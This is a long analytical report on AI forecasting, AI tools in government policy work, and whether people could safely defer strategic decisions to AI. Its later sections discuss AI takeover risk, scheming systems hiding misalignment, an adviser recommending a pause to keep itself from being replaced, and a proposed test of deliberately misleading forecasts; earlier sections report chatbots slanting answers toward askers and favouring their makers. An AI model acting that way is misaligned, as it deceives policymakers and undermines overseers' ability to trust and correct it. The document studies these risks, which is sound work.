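By a rough calculation, if a funder with $1 billion for AI spends $16 million of it on forecasting, the forecasts have to make the remaining $984 million about 1.6% more effective to pay for themselves. That seems achievable. But if the forecasts affect only a twentieth of that money, they have to make that portion about a third more effective, which is a lot to expect from better probabilities. The calculation leaves out any benefit to governments and companies, where the institute says it has much of its influence.

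Coefficient Giving's funding arrangements have moved closer to the commenter's view. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it had already made one grant of $1,071,000 to the institute through its programme on risks from advanced AI, to pay for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. Now that the separate forecasting fund has closed, the AI fund's staff can presumably compare a forecasting project with an alignment project and choose the better one.

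Some useful measurement takes very little time. A researcher who runs a yearly survey of predictions about AI spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that other people had spent between 20 and 60 hours on it. The survey shows whether AI is advancing faster than people expected and whose predictions have been accurate, but it isn't meant to guide any particular decision. The researcher still considered it a borderline use of time.

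AI forecasters will make other kinds of forecasting cheap as well. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Several companies now sell AI forecasts, so safety funders have less reason to pay for forecasting websites or for answers to ordinary questions. There is a stronger case for funding work that customers are less likely to pay for, such as testing whether AI forecasters can be trusted on questions about AI policy and identifying which questions officials need to answer.

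### Why officials leave forecasts unread

A former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, argues that forecasters often answer questions nobody in government has asked. They may spend weeks on the exact wording of a question about a war or a new AI model, while senior officials are often unsure which risks to think about. People who had built AI forecasting tools told the adviser that their users wanted help choosing questions more than they wanted probabilities.

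Probabilities may also be cut before a memo reaches the minister, because the officials who clear it may send it back for being too technical. The adviser had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. A forecast is more likely to be useful if it improves the memo's reasoning, even when the final version contains no percentages.

On this account, much of the benefit comes from finding out that people disagree. Two officials may both call a risk "possible" when one means 5% and the other means 45%. The first should oppose the safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100, and the second should support it. Once they write down their numbers, they can look for the reason they disagree. They don't need an especially accurate forecaster for this, and reducing the forecaster's error by another two percentage points will rarely matter to them.

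Experience with official programmes supports some of this. The British government closed its internal forecasting market, and the American intelligence agencies ended theirs. According to the adviser, donors still funded platforms and research, while projects inside government struggled for money. The adviser had once interested the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials in forecasting workshops, but no donor would pay for the workshops or for the six months needed to get through the government's purchasing process. A year later the adviser was working for the Swift Centre, which had received funding to research why governments don't use forecasts.

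Someone whose organisation runs workshops has an interest in saying that donors should fund them. Still, the account fits the regulator example, in which even an accurate forecast is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. If the account is right, the shortage is of people who understand both forecasting and government. Many of them could also do good work in AI governance, so forecasting projects may compete with governance more for staff than for money.

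The institute's chief executive gives two further reasons. Officials prefer to cite recognised experts, who rarely contribute to forecasting websites, but the institute recruits such experts for its studies. Officials also want forecasts that take account of confidential documents, which an AI forecaster could read on a government's own computers.

Officials also have some reason to be cautious about the forecasts themselves. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that events generally happened about as often as the platforms had predicted, but that forecasts were systematically biased in some of the highest-stakes areas.

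Alexander doubts that better AI forecasters will change many policies. Governments already keep policies that hardly any expert supports, and he sees no obvious reason they would listen to one more expert just because it is a machine. In his more hopeful scenario, AI systems make a number of striking and correct predictions over the next several years, and people gradually learn to rely on them.

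### Predicting what a policy would do

A regulator choosing between policies needs a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action. For example, the answer to "How likely is a serious AI-enabled cyberattack next year if the government requires developers to test their models first?" is more useful to someone deciding whether to require the tests than the answer to the same question without the condition.

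Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. They also give people little reason to bet on events that are unlikely or many years away. An AI system will answer as many conditional questions as its user can afford, but it may not answer them well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI would probably get better at conditional questions gradually. They thought it was still worse at them than the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

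Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a regulator. Suppose a testing rule halves the annual risk of a serious incident, but governments mostly adopt it when they are already alarmed.

| Kind of year | Chance of an incident with the rule | Chance without the rule | Chance that the government has the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Calm | 2% | 4% | 10% |

If both kinds of year are equally common, the chance of an incident is 9.1% in years with the rule and 6.9% in years without it. These figures are correct as forecasts, but a regulator who took the difference between them as the effect of the rule would abolish a rule that works. The regulator needs a causal forecast, which compares the same year with and without the rule.

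One way to get closer is to ask separately about each set of circumstances, as the table does. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use a different function when the condition is something they control, such as how much to give to a project. That function forecasts the result of each choice, assuming the customer makes it deliberately.

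In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch used its system to forecast the results of 18 AI safety funding proposals with and without a donation. The system estimated that ControlAI, a campaign group, had a 39% chance of getting 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements with no donation and a 70% chance with the full $1 million. For Timaeus, an alignment research group, the estimated chance that two outside safety organisations would use its methods was 46% with no donation and 49% with $589,000. These forecasts are almost enough to compare a governance grant with an alignment grant, but a donor still has to decide how much a signature is worth compared with a research method. The exercise shows what such advice might look like, but it isn't evidence that any donor followed it.

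Causal forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a rule. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, much as Carlsmith suggested doing with simulated societies. They can use the game to test whether AI systems confuse correlation with causation, but not whether those systems understand real governments.

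Forecasters have found questions about AI itself especially difficult. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the famous unsolved Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months. The institute's chief executive has also been disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. A regulator who relied on these forecasts might have prepared for new dangers too late.

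Alexander expects forecasts to influence people in AI safety more easily than politicians, because many in AI safety already take forecasts seriously. His own experience suggests that this has limits. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a verified treaty to slow AI development, and got 1% and 2.2%. He continued to support the campaign for such a treaty, arguing that the systems had not been tested on similar questions. The campaign's donors would in any case need a conditional forecast of how much their money would raise the chance of a treaty. A donation that raised it from 1% to 2% could be excellent, even though the treaty would still probably fail.

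## AI tools for policy analysis and regulation

Officials who don't read forecasts may still use AI for everyday work. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes how governments in Britain, Germany and Switzerland have given officials chatbots for research, summaries and ideas. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, 5,330 officials used a chatbot called Redbox at its peak, for tasks such as condensing long documents and drafting briefing notes. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was astonished that an AI tool could suggest specific wording for a pension law.

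AI can also scan for emerging issues. Companies sell tools that track new laws, and the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a system that picks out points raised by only a few members of the public, as well as common ones. Some of the most detailed published tests of AI policy tools are of those that sort public comments.

### Consult

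The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built Consult to sort the responses by theme. Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. A language model then labels each answer with the themes that appear in it, and a dashboard shows how common each theme is.

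The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. It measures agreement between Consult and the reviewer with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted and the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the F1 score is 0.8.

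Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Differences between Consult and the reviewers moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings. The Incubator concluded that Consult sorts responses at least as well as people do.

That comparison favors Consult, because the reviewers saw its answers before giving their own. If two reviewers each independently changed a fifth of Consult's answers, Consult would agree with each reviewer 80% of the time, but the reviewers would agree with each other only 64% to 68% of the time, depending on how often they made the same change to the answers they both changed. Consult would have the higher agreement rate even if every change corrected a real mistake.

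The transport department tested its own tool, which scored 0.93 when reviewers corrected its answers and 0.75 when they worked without seeing them. The two tests used different consultations, which may explain some of the gap. Where the department could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, so the claim that such tools match human sorters is plausible.

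Finding the right themes is harder. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers marked 793 answers as containing something missing from the list of themes, while Consult marked only 47. Officials also split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew they would need that detail for coming decisions. In a consultation on AI, the most important response might be the only one to describe a new way of misusing a model, and a ranking by frequency would put it last.

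Consult took about two hours and £240 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The experts had less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. At 19 seconds each, the median in the benefits evaluation, that would have taken about 264 hours. Much of the saving therefore depends on officials being willing to leave most responses unread.

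The UK government also reported that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But agreeing with either of two groups is easier than agreeing with one in particular. A tool that agreed with each group 60% of the time, independently, would agree with at least one of them 84% of the time. Consult's lead is smaller on F1 scores, which were 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between the groups.

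The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year, but in September 2026 the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still described tests on a small number of live consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027.

Consult sorts consultation responses, which gives officials more time to decide what the responses mean for policy. The time saved could let a small AI regulator consult on an extra rule. The government pays for the tool, so it draws little or no money from the funders who support alignment research.

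### When cheaper compliance justifies a stricter rule

AI tools can also change which rules are worth making. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will do much of the work that AI regulation demands of companies. These systems could test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents and write the reports that regulators require. One author generally leans towards regulating AI and the other against it, but they agree that cheaper compliance would reduce the conflict between safety and innovation.

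Suppose a regulator can require either a basic or a thorough safety test before a company releases a model, and automation cuts the cost of both by three-quarters.

| | Basic test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 6 | 10 |
| Cost today | 4 | 12 |
| Net benefit today | 2 | −2 |
| Cost after automation | 1 | 3 |
| Net benefit after automation | 5 | 7 |

The regulator should require the basic test today and the thorough one after automation. If the rule stays the same, automation raises the net benefit from 2 to 5. Changing the rule to require the thorough test then raises it to 7. The tool therefore makes revising rules more valuable, so it complements AI governance.

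The result depends on how much of the work AI can do. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that makes companies wait six months before distributing a model, a delay that no software can shorten. Some tests also need people to try to misuse the model. If 5 of the thorough test's 12 units are costs that AI cannot reduce, automation lowers the total only to 6.75. The net benefit is then 3.25, and the basic test remains the better choice. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects compliance costs to nearly vanish, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of them to remain.

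### A law that waits for the technology

A legislature that passes a thorough rule before AI tools can do much of the compliance work would impose the rule's full cost. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a law into force only once AI can do most of that work. Their example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that greatly help untrained people engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every company covered by the law, and wrongly flag or wrongly clear no more than 1% of models.

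The main objection to a cost-based trigger is that the danger may arrive before the test is cheap enough to bring the rule into force. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk, and say that the appeal of a trigger depends on whether lawmakers worry more about acting too early or too late. In the table's example, if the danger grew until the thorough test would prevent a harm of 30, the rule would be worth its present cost of 12, but a trigger based only on cost would keep it out of force. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the basic test at once and setting a date when the thorough one becomes mandatory whatever it costs.

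The 1% standard is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. That many dangerous models are unlikely to exist, and building them would create the danger the law is meant to prevent. O'Keefe and Frazier add that a malicious developer could use an accurate test as a training target for a model that helps people make pathogens.

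Cheap tests also depend on companies reporting honestly. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* warns that companies commonly give regulators inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. Regulation also has drawbacks besides the cost of compliance, such as keeping useful products off the market.

In an early test of this idea, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), legal experts rated 120 descriptions of fictional AI systems, from 1 to 5, for how likely each was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient, scoring above the experts on 54% of the descriptions and below them on 2%. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. But the experts sometimes disagreed sharply,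 giving one credit-scoring system ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The study tested only whether models could judge a written description, and a real company's description might be false.

Companies will pay for compliance tools but may prefer lenient ones, so safety funders would probably achieve more by testing these tools than by building another.

### Errors, slant and lost skills

The most visible failures are invented sources, which anyone can catch by looking up the references. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a study of health care staff shortages that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province. The study cited several non-existent papers under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI inventions that embarrassed governments.

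Slant is harder to catch, because every fact in a slanted answer may be correct. Marsh's team had a chatbot answer two emails that asked which position on AI regulation the evidence most strongly supported. It told the office of a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules that the evidence supported strong rules. It told Merz's office, which was worried about burdens on business, that the evidence supported caution. It expressed "medium" confidence both times. Each email stated the sender's concerns, so the test doesn't show whether the chatbot was responding to those or to the politician's name. Marsh says the tests were small and the pattern wasn't universal.

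In another test, an argument for nuclear power received a credibility rating of 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to a university institute and 0.58 when attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. But people often find an argument more convincing when it comes from someone who would normally reject it. A chatbot that rates such arguments as less credible might discount an AI company's admission that its own product is dangerous, even though a regulator should take that admission especially seriously.

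Nobody outside government knows how much such answers affect policy. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with chatbots, particularly Claude. When Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

Loss of expertise is the risk with the weakest evidence. Marsh cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, but no measurements of officials' skills before and after they began using chatbots. The Consult evaluations measured how long reviewers took, but not how well they understood the subject afterwards. An official who reads 500 letters about disability benefits probably learns things that a table of themes leaves out. The Scottish reviewers nevertheless wanted to stop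 checking every response, and advised other departments to trust Consult's themes more.

### Regulating AI companies with their own products

When an official asks a chatbot whether AI companies need stricter rules, the company that makes the chatbot has a stake in the answer. That is unlikely for a question about bus lanes. Britain's justice ministry has arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini. Even Redbox, the government's own chatbot, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

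In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect their makers. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company than to the others, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. On a scale where 1 means always favouring the maker and always criticising its rivals, xAI's models scored 0.15.

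DeepSeek's model was asked in one prompt whether a report that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It answered no, because the claim was unproven and came from a competitor. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, but the answer is reasonable enough that an official who read it alone would have no grounds to suspect bias. The bias is visible only across many comparisons, and it could push every official who uses the model in the same direction.

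Whether a model favors its developer may also depend on the question. In a test from *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post and estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not give higher estimates when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini gave a lower one when the post tagged Google.

Very little of this research concerns AI governance. The Consult evaluations covered benefits, cosmetic procedures and water. Marino and colleagues used fictional AI systems, and Marsh's example on AI regulation was a single pair of emails. Finke and Casper mostly asked about scandals rather than laws. O'Keefe and Frazier make an argument but report no measurements. Nobody has shown that these tools lead regulators of AI to make better or worse rules.

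The proposed remedies are therefore largely untested. Marsh wants officials to try several versions of each prompt, record them and explain why they accepted or rejected the answer. That would expose bias caused by phrasing, but a model biased towards its maker may give much the same answer to every version. Governments can also run their own systems, as Switzerland does with a chatbot built on an open model from Meta. This gives them more control over their data but doesn't remove bias the model learned in training. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators approve compliance tools only when several vendors offer them. Their main aim is to keep prices down, but this rule would also let a regulator avoid inspecting a company with that company's own model. A rival's model could be biased too, since the rival may gain from a harsh verdict.

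A regulator could measure the problem directly by asking several models its own questions, swapping the companies' names, and checking which answers change. But the people best able to design such comparisons are often the specialists who test models for dangerous abilities, and a government may have only a few of them.

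## Strategic advice from AI and the decision to defer to it

A regulator who uses a chatbot to sort consultation responses still decides what the rule will be. Some researchers hope AI systems will soon give leaders good advice on the much larger question of whether to build AI far more capable than people. Others think people may have to let AI systems make that decision and most of the decisions that follow from it.

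### Errors that better beliefs might prevent

The hope for better advice rests on Lukas Finnveden's view, in his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", meaning avoidable mistakes. Very few powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance that it will. He would more than halve his own estimate of that chance if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it.

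The argument also requires that people who learned the true risk would act differently, and that their actions could prevent a takeover. For better beliefs to halve the risk, both conditions must hold in at least half of the cases where AI would otherwise take over.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) show how much people's decisions could matter. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which needs the most political will, and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. To halve the risk in a world heading for Plan E, accurate beliefs would need about a 55% chance of producing Plan A instead.

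Some people who know the risk carry on anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes several of them from one week in September. Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He stayed, though his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned over the race. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

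These examples don't count equally against Finnveden. Pachocki and Hubinger accept the danger, but neither can stop a rival company. Bessent belongs to a government that could negotiate a joint slowdown, but he said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". That is hard to reconcile with believing that winning the race might also be fatal.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that puts its survival first has a strong reason to attack before the race is over. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of the superintelligence it builds. A government that followed this argument might well change its policy.

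Finnveden's estimate is therefore plausible if accurate beliefs reach governments that can make a deal, and each government knows that the other shares them. It is much less so if only the staff of AI companies hold these beliefs. Companies' financial interests also matter. The New York legislator Alex Bores observed that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits.

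### Deferring to AI in a rush

Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, considers what a company should do if nobody manages to slow the AI race. He uses "defer" to mean letting AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers and choosing the strategy. People would stop checking each decision, but they could still give orders, shut the systems down and decide what they want from the longer-term future.

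Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless one. Its AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, but they think 50 times faster and run in thousands of copies. If people had to understand each result before the systems moved on, they would spend most of the three months reading. Greenblatt thinks deferring to the systems is probably the best option left to a company that can't get more time. He would much rather get more time, and says that deferring in a rush poses "huge risks".

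The systems would have to align the next generation of AI and gain time for that work, for example by negotiating with rival projects or persuading a government to restrain those projects. They would also have to decide when to build more capable AI and when to wait, since waiting too long could let the reckless company overtake them.

A system that decides to spend two more months on alignment will never find out what would have happened otherwise, and if it should have spent four, it may not get a second chance. Greenblatt therefore lists wisdom among the requirements, meaning good judgement even with little or no feedback. He doesn't expect commercial pressure to produce enough of it, because companies mostly improve what their customers can check. By default, AI could become excellent at AI research and still be poor at deciding what to do about AI risk.

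In earlier cases, such as forecasting, epistemic AI helps a person who then decides, so its quality is separate from the alignment of AI systems. But a system that makes the decision itself could have good intentions and still cause a catastrophe by reasoning its way to a false belief. Greenblatt worries that thousands of copies of an AI talking mainly to each other could form an echo chamber or go mad in some other way. Alignment researchers therefore also have to make AI systems reason well before anyone can safely defer to them.

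Greenblatt mostly rejects the idea that deep disagreement among people who work on AI safety suggests the required judgement is out of reach. He thinks AI systems that reason about as well as thoughtful people in the field, such as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Nate Soares of MIRI, would probably be good enough. In his view, bad choices within that range might make the work five times slower without ruining it.

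That answer assumes Soares is wrong to think people shouldn't yet attempt technical alignment. If he is right, an AI system with the judgement of someone who disagreed with him would attempt it anyway and fail, which is far worse than being slow.

### Systems that improve their successors

The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to make the next ones better. The hope is that they would be in what Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so, while avoiding disasters.

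Suppose each generation passes on only 80% of the flaws it inherited. After ten generations, about 11% of the original flaws remain. But if each generation increases the number of flaws by 10%, there are 2.6 times as many after ten generations. A small difference at the start could therefore decide whether flaws shrink or grow. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not about how hard it is to reach. One difficulty is that a system can't deliberately remove a flaw it doesn't recognise, and safety assessments are especially prone to unrecognised errors.

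Staying in the basin also takes effort that a rival could spend on capabilities. Greenblatt measures this effort relative to the effort needed to make the systems more capable, and calls the ratio the deference-goodness tax. The tax could be negligible or ten times the capabilities effort.

Suppose the careful company has a three-month lead, and its rival produces a new generation every month with the same computing power. If the tax is 50%, each generation takes the careful company six weeks, and the rival catches up after six generations. The lead lasts 30 generations with a 10% tax and one generation with a 300% tax. The systems can extend the lead if they persuade the rival to slow down or adopt their safety methods. Greenblatt also expects the tax to fall over time, because extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, helps this work more than it helps capabilities research.

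He tentatively gives the systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead, assuming a good start. Most of his analysis sets aside the possibility that the first systems are scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty. If the chance of a good start were only 50%, and a bad start always ended in failure, a 90% chance of success after a good start would mean a 45% chance overall.

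### An adviser that recommends stopping

AI systems with good judgement might conclude that nobody should build their successors yet. Wei Dai argued in 2026 that this could prevent disaster. In an intelligence explosion, Carlsmith's capabilities loop would run too fast for people to follow. Dai suggests making near-human AI better at strategy, so it could see that nobody, itself included, is ready to align a superintelligence. It could then advise people to pause and help them arrange the pause.

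Dai previously hoped to make AI good at philosophy, so that it could help solve the underlying problems. Strategy may be an easier target, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, mentions the similar possibility that models which can't solve alignment might be "sufficiently wise to halt development".

The advice can prevent an explosion only if the AI system reaches the right conclusion and says so, and people then believe it and act on it. Each of these steps could fail.

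Informal polls by the AI company Opper suggest that present models can draw sensible conclusions from a risk they are given. Opper asked models to imagine being an early human-level AI that had calculated the chance of disaster. It reports that 48 of 49 models voted to stop development permanently when the chance was 50%, and 28 of 46 voted to continue when it was 1%. But a real adviser would have to estimate the risk itself, and people disagree about that estimate. In another poll, *AI Roundtable Debate*, Opper described the arguments for and against a pause without specifying the risk. All six models chose to keep racing but slow down moderately.

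Anthropic has tested its models' judgement on a smaller scale. It took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher was about to make a poor choice, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the Mythos Preview model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic selected both sets of moments by how well the researcher had done, so neither fairly compares the models with researchers. But the results suggest that such advice is most useful to people who can already tell when they are going wrong.

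An honest AI adviser might tell an AI company's staff that their employer is being reckless. Redwood Research points out that this gives the company a reason to train the opinion out of the model, or to avoid giving the model good judgement at all. A company could train the opinion out without intending any deception, simply by rewarding answers that its staff found balanced and constructive. AlgorithmWatch's test with two politicians' emails showed that a chatbot can slant its answer towards the person asking.

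Many people have already recommended slowing AI development. For example, Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader of Dai's argument objected that many people already understand the danger well enough and lack only the power to coordinate everyone else. An AI adviser that also recommends slowing down adds something only if leaders trust it more than they trust the people already saying so, or if it can help with the coordination.

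Forethought offers two reasons to think AI advice could earn more trust. Finnveden expects people to be more willing to invest in a new way of finding the truth before they know what it will show, because they assume it will support what they already believe. So the best time for governments to agree on how to build and test an AI adviser is before it gives any advice about a pause. He also suggests that rival political camps train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether these reach the same conclusions. The US government is unlikely to trust a Chinese model that recommends restraint, but it might listen if an American model recommended the same.

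A company's leaders may believe an AI's strategic advice and still choose a riskier course. Greenblatt imagines leaders who can choose between a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of takeover, and a 20% chance of building it themselves with no such risk. Everyone else would want them to take the second option, but ambitious leaders might take the first. They could also tell their AI systems to proceed as fast as possible, which would waste much of the benefit of having wise systems.

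Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It says a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would only change which company leads. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides.

Suppose each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success. A single government then has a 41% chance of following good advice. If two governments must both follow it, and share only the first step, the chance falls to 21%. In practice the governments' decisions would be linked, because each would be more willing to stop if it expected the other to. That is a reason to use AI for verification and negotiation, which Carlsmith lists under capability restraint, as well as for advice. But the link also means that conflicting advice could make things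 worse. If one country's system recommends stopping and the other's recommends continuing, the first country has learned that its rival probably won't stop.

### The case for handing over earlier

To give this advice, an AI system would need to be skilled at conceptual reasoning, the kind Carlsmith considered hardest to check. According to a September 2026 summary of Greenblatt's work, better conceptual reasoning would also let a careful company defer to AI sooner, and to less capable systems.

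The summary describes a hypothetical company whose rival is three months from an intelligence explosion. Dealing with that danger might take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the normal human pace, so the company would have to work 100 to 500 times faster than usual. If AI systems think 50 times faster than people, and having far more of them speeds the work up another ten times, they could just about manage it. But if people have to follow the work as it happens, the speed-up might be only about ten times, even with good tools for checking it.

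On these assumptions the company has to defer to an AI system and must choose which one. A more capable system reasons better, but is also more likely to be scheming and better at hiding it. Improving only conceptual reasoning would let the company defer to a less capable system. The company would also spend less time training that system, leaving more time to test it and more time for it to work. AI companies are likely to neglect this kind of reasoning, so outsiders who build tests and training data for it could make a real difference.

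The main objection is that a scheming system also benefits from thinking clearly about its situation. The summary replies that scheming also requires other abilities, such as reasoning in ways that people can't read, so better conceptual reasoning would only partly help a schemer. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it would help. One reader argued that in some kinds of AI system, the tendency to scheme would grow in direct proportion to conceptual reasoning ability. Such a system might not have noticed that its goals conflict with people's, and better reasoning would help it notice.

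The case also depends on how the company behaves. If it uses the improvement to stop training sooner, the risk falls. If it trains until a fixed date, its system ends up somewhat better at scheming and otherwise just as capable. If it never defers to AI, people remain the bottleneck and the improvement brings little benefit. Strategic reasoning would also help a chief executive or a government that wanted to use AI to seize power. And deferring to AI early gives up the chance that something else will go right first, such as a rival project suffering a setback or a government stepping in.

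### Why good advice needs alignment

An adviser with hostile aims can do more damage the more skilful it is. Let *q* be the chance that an adviser is honest. Suppose that following its advice is worth *V* if it is honest and costs *L* if it isn't, and that people can't tell the difference. The expected value of following it is

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*

If *V* and *L* are both 100 and *q* is 60%, the advice is worth 20. If the adviser becomes twice as skilful, so that *V* and *L* both double, the advice is worth 40. But if *q* is 40%, the same improvement lowers its value from −20 to −40. Dai acknowledges this problem and warns that making AI better at strategy could help misaligned systems take over.

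Alignment research raises *q*. Raising it from 60% to 70% adds 20 to the value of the original adviser and 40 to the value of the more skilful one. Alignment research and better advisers are therefore complements in this example, but alignment has to progress far enough first, because making the adviser more skilful does harm if *q* is below 50%.

Relying on an AI's advice about whether alignment is good enough to proceed is circular. The advice is worth having only if the AI is aligned, which is a large part of what the person asking wants to know.

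An AI system's recommendation to pause doesn't show that the system is trustworthy, because it could be trying to preserve its present goals by preventing a successor from replacing it. But people could still check its arguments, and a mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken launch. They therefore need less confidence in an adviser that recommends stopping than in one that recommends going ahead.

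### Partial ways out

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) argues that people can train a good adviser without knowing the right answers, as long as they can recognise good ways of improving one's beliefs, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Human graders could score how AI systems handle questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as the effect of student loans on university enrolment, rather than questions like gun control.

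To test whether the training worked, developers could remove everything written after 2020 from the training data, then check whether the systems forecast later events better than people did and rediscovered the main research findings since then. Forecasting records only cover questions with known answers, but rediscovering research is closer to the work people want to delegate. Greenblatt suggests using research that organisations such as MIRI never published, which the models can't have seen.

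Greenblatt also proposes a long trial run, in which the systems could carry out a project lasting a fifth as long as the time they would have after the handover. At 50 times human speed, they would do almost two years of human work in two weeks. But people might then need many months to judge the result, because checking conceptual work can take nearly as long as doing it.

All these tests work best on a system that isn't trying to pass them. Clymer says the method fails if the systems are seriously misaligned from the start, for example because they want to maximise human approval. To test what would happen in that case, Finnveden's Forethought essay proposes that one team train an AI adviser to give subtly misleading forecasts about the next year, while researchers check whether the people using it notice. If the users are fooled, they should assume that a scheming adviser could also fool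 them about the more distant future.

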